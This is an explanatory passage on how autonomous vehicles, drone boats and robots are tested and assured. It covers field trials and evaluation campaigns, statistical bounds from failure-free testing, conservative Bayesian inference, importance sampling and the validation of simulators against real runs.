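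Meanwhile, use of the boats has grown. In July 2026 US forces sent three of Saronic's Corsair boats against a naval base in Iran, and a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the hulk of an old warship off Hawaii. The strike on the hulk showed that the warhead worked, but it provides much less evidence about autonomy because an operator may have steered the boat. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that operators can steer a GARC by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, but doesn't specify which method the unit used. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) notes that the United States tested radio-controlled bomb boats in 1944 and 1945.

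*US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy has also ordered 30 medium uncrewed vessels, and *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reports the first deployment of a medium vessel that October. Trials of a 16-foot boat are weak evidence about these larger vessels, except where the two share software, communications or procedures.

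### AUKUS trials of resilient autonomy

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States cooperate on defence technology through the AUKUS partnership. They have run a series of trials to test whether AI from one country works on another's machines and keeps working under attack.

The first trial took place at Upavon airfield in England in April 2023. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) says that the partners put jointly developed AI on one another's autonomous systems for a reconnaissance mission to detect and track military targets in real time. According to Defence Online, the "world firsts" that the organisers claimed included exchanging AI models between the partners and retraining models while the aircraft were flying.

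Retraining a model in flight could be very useful if an enemy changes its camouflage. It also makes trial results harder to use as evidence, because the model changes during the flight. A detection rate averaged over the whole flight would not describe the model as it was at takeoff or at landing. The testers would need to save each version and score it separately, preferably on the same set of images.

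The next trial, TORVICE, tested robotic ground vehicles from Britain and the United States in South Australia in late 2023. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) reports that the trial examined whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network in a contested environment. The vehicles faced electronic warfare, according to IRIA's *AUKUS conducts trials for advanced AI-controlled robotic vehicles*. They stood in for missile launchers but carried no weapons. The UK government says the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors.

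In March 2024 the partners took the work to Project Convergence, a large American-led exercise in California. *AUKUS partners takes further steps in co-ordinated autonomy and AI-enabled operations* (Felstead, 2024) confirms the place and date. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the partners ran AI algorithms in sequence there to support target detection and decision-making.

The results that the three governments chose to publicise mostly showed that the parts worked together, sometimes for the first time. These results are evidence of compatibility, since one success is enough to show that a connection is possible. Resilience is a matter of degree, so judging it from TORVICE would require comparing missions with and without electronic attack, using the same vehicles and routes. For example, if the vehicles completed 18 of 20 missions without an attack and nine of 20 with one,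 the attack halved their success rate. Without that comparison, the nine successes could equally be explained by a route that was too hard for the vehicles even when they were not under attack.

### Evaluation campaigns

An evaluation campaign tests one or more systems under a common protocol with common measures, usually over several rounds. This addresses some of the complaints about single trials. Every team faces the same tasks, so nobody can pick the one that suits their robot. The organisers keep some conditions secret, such as obstacle positions, so that teams can't prepare for those exact conditions. Teams know beforehand how the organisers will score them, and a later round shows whether they have fixed what went wrong.

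The French Army uses its CoHoMa challenge to study how people and robots work together in the field. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which operators in a vehicle direct ground robots outside and must reach successive lines of territory without being detected. The rules do not specify which tasks the robots must perform autonomously.

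That freedom makes the contest realistic, because an army wants to get across the ground and may not care how. But a team could do well through skilful remote control, so its success would be poor evidence for the autonomy software. A judge interested in that software would also need to know how often the operators intervened and how long they spent steering. A team might also finish the course without its robots needing some of the behaviours that Farrell and colleagues list as still lacking guarantees, such as stopping and warning the operator when the robot can't find a way through, or retracing its route when it loses communication.

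France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, took a more analytical approach in the ROSE challenge, a civilian campaign that began in 2018. Four teams built robots to remove weeds from within crop rows, where the machine must tell a weed from a seedling a few centimetres away. The organisers prepared plots with crops and weeds, held repeated rounds, and assessed plant recognition separately from weeding. If a robot leaves half the weeds standing, separate scores help to show whether it failed to detect them or detected them but failed to remove them.

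Even in a well-run campaign, it is hard to compare one round with the next. A robot's score may rise from 70 to 85 per cent between two summers because its software is better, the second summer was drier, or the team has learned what the organisers like to test. Running the unchanged robot from the first summer alongside the new one would help separate these causes. If the old robot's score also rises to 80 per cent, most of the gain came from the conditions.

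A system can also rank first without being good enough to use. The best of four weeding robots may still destroy too much of the crop for a farmer to buy it, so buyers need the scores and a minimum standard that doesn't depend on which other systems entered.

### What eleven projects left open

Farrell and colleagues compare CoHoMa with ten other projects, from hospital triage to space robotics, setting out what evidence each has and what remains unsolved. Researchers had discussed the projects at a workshop in 2024, so the selection is a convenience sample, not a survey of the field. Five of the eleven projects show the pattern.

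| Project | Evidence so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm for grasping space debris | Proofs about the software, run-time monitoring, results with deliberately injected faults | Whether results in simulation carry over to hardware |
| Drone for inspecting mines | Safety analysis, laboratory tests and simulation | Stronger evidence for harsh conditions underground |
| Warehouse robots in ARIAC, a US competition | Monitoring of a safety rule in a simulated warehouse | Whether benchmark results carry over to industry |
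| Underwater vehicle that follows pipes | Analysis of its neural networks and of the whole control loop | An uncertain environment that it can only partly observe |
| CoHoMa | Preliminary evidence from scenarios | Which tasks to automate, and guarantees for key behaviours |

Eight of the eleven projects list simulation among their methods, while only four list physical or laboratory tests. None offers a record of regular service as evidence. The open problems often concern the move from a model or test site to the real operating environment, which field trials are meant to help with.

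The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs ARIAC, in which teams control a floor robot, an overhead robot and four automated vehicles in a simulated warehouse. Researchers used it to check whether the overhead robot kept the required distance from a simulated human worker while the robots also had a job to finish, which a test of the safety function alone would not show. This evidence is useful but limited, because a real worker may act in ways that the simulation's programmers did not anticipate.

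### The case for staged demonstrations

Demonstrations are often staged, as sceptics object. The organisers choose the day and the place, may rehearse, and invite people they want to impress. They also choose what to announce. In April 2025 the Navy office then buying the drone boats praised a demonstration of their control software on LinkedIn as "a major step forward". That month, the Navy safety report recorded that Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The post and the report may concern different tests, but an outsider would have seen only the post.

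But as with Kass's best-chance scenarios, staging weakens evidence from a success much more than evidence from a failure. If a boat stalls in front of an audience on a course its makers chose, it has a problem they couldn't fix even when they badly wanted to. The July collision happened at such an event.

Many of the faults that field trials reveal lie between parts that work well enough separately. A simulation contains only the parts and connections that its programmers put in. They could have modelled a boat that switches itself on while under tow, or an outage that cuts off two dozen boats at once, but only if someone had thought of it first. Physical tests of the debris-grasping arm also revealed gaps where hardware limits affected requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

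This argument for demonstrations holds only if the people who judge the system learn of the failures. The public learned of the July collision because someone gave Reuters the videos. An authority deciding whether to field the boats should have the logs of every run, including those that ended under tow, and should ask what the developers did with them. In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, on a robot that hands table legs to a person, the researchers used what they learned from physical experiments, simulation and formal proofs to correct the models and requirements behind the other methods. Navy engineers could likewise add the June accident's tow rope and mistaken command to their simulator and test every later version of the software against them.

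## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

A run of trials without a failure doesn't prove that a system never fails. A boat that hits something in one encounter out of a hundred will usually get through ten encounters without a collision. Failure-free trials do put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls as trials accumulate, but the strictest safety claims need more trials than anyone can run.

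### The bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks a confidence level C, commonly 95 per cent, and finds the failure probability at which a clean run would have a chance of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, which gives p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

The tester also rejects any higher failure probability, because it would make the clean run even less likely. For rare failures at 95 per cent confidence, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to support a claim, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

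Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, n trials would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent probability of being safe, which would also depend on how likely it seemed to be safe before the test.

If the X-62A's 21 flights had been failure-free trials of one unchanging system, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per flight would be 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3 per cent. An aircraft that failed on an average of one flight in eight would still have had a 6 per cent chance of completing all 21 without a failure.

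Under the formula, testers need 2,995 failure-free trials to support a claim that a weapon takes at most one wrong action in 1,000 engagements. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 trials in total.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the formula to driverless cars. In 2013, the death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

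That is a minimum, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5 per cent chance of none. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, it would need to be about 13 times safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the driving needed to show a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, allowing for some deaths. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. The human death rate is unlikely to stay the same for that long, since it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

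Claims about more common events need much less driving. Demonstrating the human rate of reported injuries takes at least 3.9 million failure-free miles, and demonstrating the human rate of reported crashes takes at least 1.6 million. The hundred cars could drive these distances in two months and one month respectively. Road testing alone can therefore support a claim about crashes in general long before it can support one about deaths.

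### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a far stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil airliners, though the official figure left out software faults. They don't find this unreasonable, because a critical system that fails at that rate would still have a 10 per cent chance of causing one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating that rate by testing at 95 per cent confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system.

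*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) reports a similar result for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The system's mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. One failure is far too few for a good estimate.

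According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting a million more.

Engineers have tried several ways to avoid this much testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend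 for one program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough for the ten-hour flight. The last bug alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre ones could make an excellent system. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

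Faster computers have helped more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that testers can now simulate very long runs. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is set up correctly and whether the software that checks the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, assessors were to assume that safety software fails at least once in 10,000 demands. Testing to that level takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which may well be affordable for a simple shutdown system.

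### What the formula assumes

The bound holds only if the system stays the same throughout, the trials are independent, test conditions occur as often as they will in service, and somebody notices every failure. All four requirements are hard to meet for autonomous systems.

Changes to a system between trials weaken the evidence from failure-free testing the most. The X-62A's software, for example, kept changing. If each flight carried a new version, the last version flew only once, and one flight without failure gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on its probability of failure. The 13.3 per cent bound would still apply to the last version if no change had made the software worse, because every earlier version would then have been at least as likely to fail. But the flights alone can't establish that no change did. If the final update had introduced a fault that causes failure on half of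 flights, the last flight would still have had an even chance of succeeding.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new software for a long time. They cite evidence that another repair is as likely to reduce a large system's reliability as to improve it once the system has a long history of repairs.

Growth models are meant for software that changes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted them to 51 months of takeovers by Waymo's test drivers. A longer paper by the same team, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), recommends using the models' forecasts for planning but not for safety decisions.

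Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent either, as with the 6,000 answers to 20 problems in DASH-2. If the weapon's testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each to reach 3,000 engagements, and every run of a scenario ends the same way, the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Most cases are less extreme, but *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports earlier findings that even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly.

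The test conditions matter just as much. Suppose a patrol boat meets fog in one in ten encounters and fails in half of those. Its failure rate in service is then at least 5 per cent, but 3,000 failure-free encounters in clear weather would not reveal this. For military systems, the enemy also chooses some of the conditions. An enemy who finds an image that fools a detector will use it repeatedly, so an input that was one in a million during testing may become common in service.

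The true bound is inversely proportional to the share of failures that observers catch. If they would catch only half, the bound is twice what the formula gives, and supporting the same claim takes twice as many trials. The share could be lower still for a planning aid that makes subtle errors.

It can also be unclear whether a failure has happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned move or overrides it. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the override, and their answer depends on their model.

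Salako and Muhammad add that failure records should distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. They show that without this distinction, even an assessor who tries to use the records cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The main reply to these large numbers is that assessors rarely start from complete ignorance. By the time a driverless car reaches public roads, its makers have run it in simulation, analysed its design and tested its emergency stop. Bayesian statistics lets assessors count that evidence. Before the test, they express their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then they update it with the test results.

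A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is far more detail than anyone can justify. When a test produces few or no failures, that invented detail can determine the conclusion.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

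The weapon in the earlier example has a limit of one wrong action in 1,000. Its engineers aimed for one in 100,000, and before the test an assessor is 90 per cent confident that they succeeded. If 1,000 different systems each had the same evidence behind them, the assessor would expect 900 to meet the engineers' goal.

In the worst case, all 900 fail exactly once in 100,000, the highest rate the goal allows, so the test wrongly counts against a few of them. The other 100 fail slightly more than once in 1,000, just over the limit, where the test is least likely to catch them.

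If every system goes through 755 trials, about 893 of the good ones and 47 of the bad ones will have no failures. A system with no failures is therefore good with probability 893/940, or 95 per cent, so 755 trials are enough where the ordinary bound required 2,995.

In general, if θ is the prior confidence that the failure probability is no higher than the goal ε, the confidence in a limit p above that goal after n clean trials is at least

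θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The number of trials depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the weapon meets its goal | Clean trials needed for 95 per cent confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5,191 |
| 50 per cent | 2,973 |
| 80 per cent | 1,574 |
| 90 per cent | 755 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in the claim before testing needs no trials, because they already have the required confidence. All the assurance then comes from whatever justified that prior confidence.

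Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the road-death rate in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report. They assumed that a company aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Given 90 per cent confidence before testing that it has met this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10 per cent confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above the RAND report's 275 million. With this kind of prior, no amount of driving without a death supports a claim that the cars are safer than the company's goal.

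To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the method requires about 186 million miles with no deaths, or 3.9 billion with one, which is about 20 times as far. After a death, the worst case is that good cars are almost perfect, because the death is then strong evidence that this car is not one of them. A company could call the death bad luck, but it would still have to drive the extra miles to support the same claim.

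### What the prior must rest on

Before a new car has driven on a public road, 90 per cent confidence that it is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting it with a separate safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for conventional verification, rather than relying on the learned driving software alone. To set the confidence level, the assessor should look at similar systems that passed similar checks, find the share that proved free of safety faults after long use, and reduce that figure to allow for doubts about the data.

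That history is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard rule for an observer with no other knowledge: if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight earlier successes. Each of those eight systems would need a service record long enough to count as a success, and all of them would have to be comparable with the new one. They know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

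A strong prior is therefore easier to defend for a simple stop function than for a new learned driving system. Even then, the prior covers only the dangers that the function can detect. A stop function that relies on the same cameras as the driving software may miss the same pedestrian. The assessor also must not count simulation runs as trials if they already helped to justify the prior.

### Using the old version's record

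Zhao and colleagues extended their method to updated software. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers, and the company replaces it with version B. The number of further miles B must drive without a death depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

- If the assessor is certain, B needs no further miles.
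- At 99 per cent confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what A needed. In the worst case, the remaining 20 per cent of belief goes to the possibility that A is almost perfect and B just misses the required rate. A's clean record is no evidence against this possibility, because an almost perfect A would produce the same record. Past a certain point, more clean miles on A even increase the driving that B needs. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. An assessor with direct evidence about B, such as a fresh verification of its safety subsystem, may do better to build a separate prior for B.

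Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper helps an operator decide how far to trust a system in its next period of use. It gives a general formula for the lowest probability, consistent with the assessor's beliefs, that software will handle its next m demands without failure. For the weapon with 90 per cent prior confidence and 755 failure-free trials, that minimum is about 95.9 per cent for the next 1,000 engagements.

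The worst-case prior is slightly different this time. In it, the doubtful tenth of systems fail about 0.89 times in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would probably have failed during the test. The change hardly affects the answer in this example, but Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst-case prior from one claim for another always gives an overly optimistic result.

Bishop and colleagues use predictions of this kind to plan staged deployment, according to Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper. An operator starts with limited use to contain the risk while there is little evidence, then expands use as safe operation raises the predicted chance of further safe operation.

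The same paper cites methods for carrying over part of the old version's record when software changes. One, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, relies on assumptions about how likely the change is to be an improvement. Another adds prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps most when the new version has been in service only briefly. Both need evidence beyond the old version's record, such as an analysis of what the developers changed and tests of those parts.

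## Simulation and scenario testing

Simulation can put an autonomous boat through millions of encounters that would take centuries at sea, and repeat them whenever the software changes. It can also test situations too dangerous to stage at sea, such as two ferries converging on a small boat in fog. But the results come from models of the boat and its surroundings, so an assessor needs evidence that the real boat would behave the same way.

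### From operating domain to test result

A United Nations working party has been developing a common assessment method for automated road vehicles. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) discusses how to apply it. Scenario testing for the invented patrol boat might go as follows.

The team starts from the operating domain, such as a strait with waves up to 1.5 metres and visibility of at least 500 metres, and builds a catalogue of scenarios. Each scenario describes the surroundings, the other vessels and what they do over time. For example, a ship crosses from the right, or a fishing boat stops directly ahead. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to get scenarios for road vehicles: engineers write them by hand, generate them from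 ranges of parameters, or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports.

A test scenario with a crossing ship can vary the ship's speed, its angle of approach, the distance at which it first comes into view, the wave height and the visibility. Recorded traffic shows the plausible range of each parameter and how often each value occurs. Ten values for each of these five parameters make 100,000 combinations, and ten parameters would make ten billion, so testers usually have to choose which to run. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to pick cases from a very large record of everyday driving so that they resemble real driving and also include high-risk cases.

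The simulator runs each case as a closed loop. It computes what the boat's sensors would receive, the boat's software chooses a steering command, and the simulator moves every vessel and repeats the cycle. Replaying a recording is not enough, because the boat's turn would not change what its sensors receive next.

The team fixes the pass criteria before the runs. The boat must stay at least 150 metres from other vessels and finish its patrol leg. The criteria also need a rule for collisions that no boat could have avoided.

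Finally, the team repeats some of the cases on a range. These should include ordinary encounters and several that the boat barely passed in simulation, where a small error in the simulator would change the result.

### What a simulated mile is worth

Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on real roads and billions of miles in simulation. A simulated mile is much weaker evidence than a real one unless the simulation covers the right situations and represents them accurately.

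Coverage is how much of the operating domain the runs reach. If a dangerous combination of events occurs once in ten million encounters, a million simulated encounters drawn from ordinary traffic have about a 10 per cent chance of including it. A team can report coverage directly, for example as the share of catalogue entries and parameter ranges it has tried.

Fidelity is how accurately the simulator represents whatever affects the result. By the formula in the previous section, three billion simulated miles without a death would put the death rate below about one in a billion miles, but only for the simulated car. If real cars crash because spray blocks their sensors, and the simulator has no spray, simulating more miles will not reveal those crashes.

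### Drawing from a harsher distribution

Importance sampling addresses the waste of running mostly easy cases. Let f(x) be the frequency of scenario x in real traffic. Testers draw scenarios from a harsher distribution g, in which dangerous ones are more common, and then give each failure a weight of f/g:

p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) over the runs that failed

Here p is the probability of failure per encounter and n is the number of runs. If g makes a scenario 500 times more common than it really is, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as g gives a nonzero probability to every scenario that can really occur and cause a failure.

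Suppose the patrol boat handles single ships perfectly but collides in one in ten encounters with two converging ships. These double encounters make up one in 1,000 of all encounters, so the true collision probability is one in 10,000 per encounter. A thousand runs drawn from real traffic would include about one double encounter and probably no collision, so the testers make half of their runs double encounters instead.

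- Of 1,000 runs, 500 are double encounters, and about 50 of those end in a collision.
- Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002.
- The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 runs to be as precise.

Any error in f carries over into the estimated collision probability. If ships actually converge in one encounter in 200, each collision should have a weight of 0.01, and the collision probability is one in 2,000, five times the original estimate. The simulation can't reveal the error because it produces the same 50 collisions whichever f is used to weight them. Extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct it.

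The testers also have to know roughly where the boat fails. Their 500 collision-free single-ship runs rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the estimate of one in 10,000. A single collision in those runs would have had a weight of about two and raised the estimate to about one in 480.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Choosing g by hand is hard when a car is surrounded by many others. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues scored each possible move by a nearby car by multiplying how often drivers make it by how much it would challenge the car under test. They then changed the behaviour of at most one car at a time.

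In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, March 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a hostile move. The rest of the traffic behaves like recorded drivers. Most moments of driving involve no danger and are no use for training the network, so the researchers left them out. In their basic experiment, this removed 99.8 per cent of the time steps.

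That experiment simulated 400 metres of two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30 per cent took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold. Cars crashed about 20,000 times more often in the trained traffic, but the weights corrected for this, and the resulting estimate agreed with the one from 234 million ordinary runs.

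The researchers then drove a real Lincoln, running open-source driving software, among virtual cars on a highway test track and an urban one. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They put the number of runs needed in ordinary traffic at 25 million and 21 million respectively, and so their headline claim is that the method speeds up testing by up to 100,000 times. The ordinary-traffic figures must have been calculated, since nobody could drive that many runs.

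Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the estimates from their own model of ordinary traffic. If cut-ins are half as common in that model as on real roads, the estimates will reflect that error. The study varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, not factors such as weather. Because the other cars in the track runs were virtual, those runs are weak evidence of whether the Lincoln's sensors would detect real ones.

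### Learned simulators

Developers now also use trained neural networks, often called world models, as simulators. These generate what the sensors would receive next, given what the vehicle does. Waymo adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to produce both camera and lidar (laser ranging) data. Its engineers can use text prompts to generate scenes with a flooded street, a tornado or an elephant. Waymo's announcement includes many such scenes but no measurements of how closely they match reality.

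*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares a learned simulator with real vehicles. Six versions of Xiaomi's driving software ranked in the same order in both, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because one scale counts good outcomes and the other counts bad ones. With only six versions, a correlation of strength 0.88 is compatible with a true strength anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99.

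Simulated failure rates can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with real ones. For example, a simulator that halved every system version's failure rate would still rank the versions correctly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that a learned simulator's scores for robots that handle objects closely tracked real scores across four tasks but were slightly too high. A developer can use such a simulator to choose the better of two robots, but an authority needs results from real runs to correct the simulated failure rate.

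### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator may hide failures that occur in reality or produce failures that don't. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both problems with a small model car on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in reality, in full simulation and in two setups that combined them. They tested two driving systems, one that used lidar to find obstacles and a neural network that steered directly from camera images.

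| Failed runs | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

To trace the lidar failures, the researchers gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the fault lay in detecting obstacles, which the simulation had made too easy. The sample is small and the car is far more basic than a road vehicle, but the camera system's results reversed completely between simulation and reality on both courses.

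Research on the gap between simulation and reality often doesn't compare failures in the two. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 107 reported measures of sensor data or detection and 96 reported measures of driving behaviour. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and 23 reported no measure at all. More realistic simulated images may help, but they don't by themselves show that a test would have the same outcome in reality.

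### Validating the simulator

*A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains*, a best-practice paper from the industry alliance IAMTS, recommends checking simulations against physical baselines. New UN rules for automated vehicles require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

For the patrol boat, the team could stage 30 encounters at sea and record the wind, the waves and every vessel's track. It would tune the simulator on 20 of them and simulate the other 10 under the recorded conditions. Useful error measures include the distance between the real and simulated tracks, the difference in closest approach, and how often the real and simulated runs give different pass or fail results.

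If the simulated boat kept up to 40 metres further away than the real one in those ten runs, the team should raise the pass mark in simulation from 150 to at least 190 metres. There would still be about a 1 in 11 chance that the next encounter produces a larger error than any of the ten.

The validation holds only for a stated range of conditions, such as waves below one metre and ships slower than 20 knots. The model car shows why the range matters. In simulation, its turning radius was 0.16 metres too small on right turns but 0.81 metres too small on left turns, an error of 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that someone had calibrated the simulation on right turns, and a team that compared only those would have thought the steering model fairly good.

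Importance sampling concentrates on near-collisions, but sea trials keep well away from collisions for safety, so the runs that determine the failure estimate may be the least validated. Trials in which a real boat avoids virtual ships could provide some of the missing validation. In the model-car study, real sensor data with virtual objects added came closest to reality.

Matched runs can also correct a biased simulator. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this by adapting a standard statistical method called control variates. In its simplest form, if the boat passes 60 per cent of its real runs and 70 per cent of the matching simulated ones, the simulator's pass rate is ten points too high. If the boat then passes 80 per cent of a much larger set of simulated cases, the team subtracts those ten points and estimates a real pass rate of 70 per cent for the larger set. With a correlation of 0.9 between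 real and simulated results, 20 matched runs can be as informative as about 105 real runs alone. But the method can't help much with rare accidents, because if the boat never fails in the real runs, the team has no real failures to match with simulated ones.

### Project Zeus

In October 2023, ten companies spent three days at Radnor Range in Wales demonstrating a test bed for uncrewed military systems. According to the Ministry of Defence's account, *Project Zeus*, they built a synthetic copy of the range that included the effects of satellite navigation, weather and terrain, and quickly linked Dstl's simulation software to existing models of the systems under test. The aim was to generate evidence in the synthetic range and validate it in live trials.

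The demonstration showed that different companies' models could work together alongside a live range. The ministry also lists longer radar and radio sensing ranges as successes, which suggests that the companies improved their equipment during the work. As with MASH, such changes make before-and-after results hard to interpret.

The ministry's account does not give the number of live or simulated runs, the difference between their results, or the criteria for agreement. A findings report may well exist, but none appears to be public. MOD's *Enduring Autonomy T&E Capability test bed concept demonstration* lists an optional report on the approach's costs, benefits, strengths and weaknesses, due about a month after the demonstration. This contract document does not name Zeus, but the contractor, customer and dates match. The ministry also redacted the detailed requirement, so outsiders can't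 tell whether it set a target for accuracy. The public evidence from Zeus therefore shows that the approach is workable, but does not yet show that its predictions are right.

### An enemy has no known frequency

Importance sampling requires f, the probability distribution of scenarios in operation, which nobody can measure for an enemy who adapts. A hypothetical patrol boat fails 2 per cent of the time against decoys, 10 per cent against jamming and 40 per cent against a swarm of small craft. If past encounters were 89 per cent decoys, 10 per cent jamming and 1 per cent swarms, its average failure rate is about 3 per cent. An enemy who notices that swarms work best will send them every time, raising the failure rate to 40 per cent.

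Testers can still estimate the failure rate for each tactic by importance sampling, because weather, sea state and civilian traffic have frequencies within a tactic. A commander then gets three figures instead of one average and can judge which tactics the enemy can use. Planning for the worst figure is cautious, perhaps too cautious if a swarm would cost the enemy more than the boat is worth.

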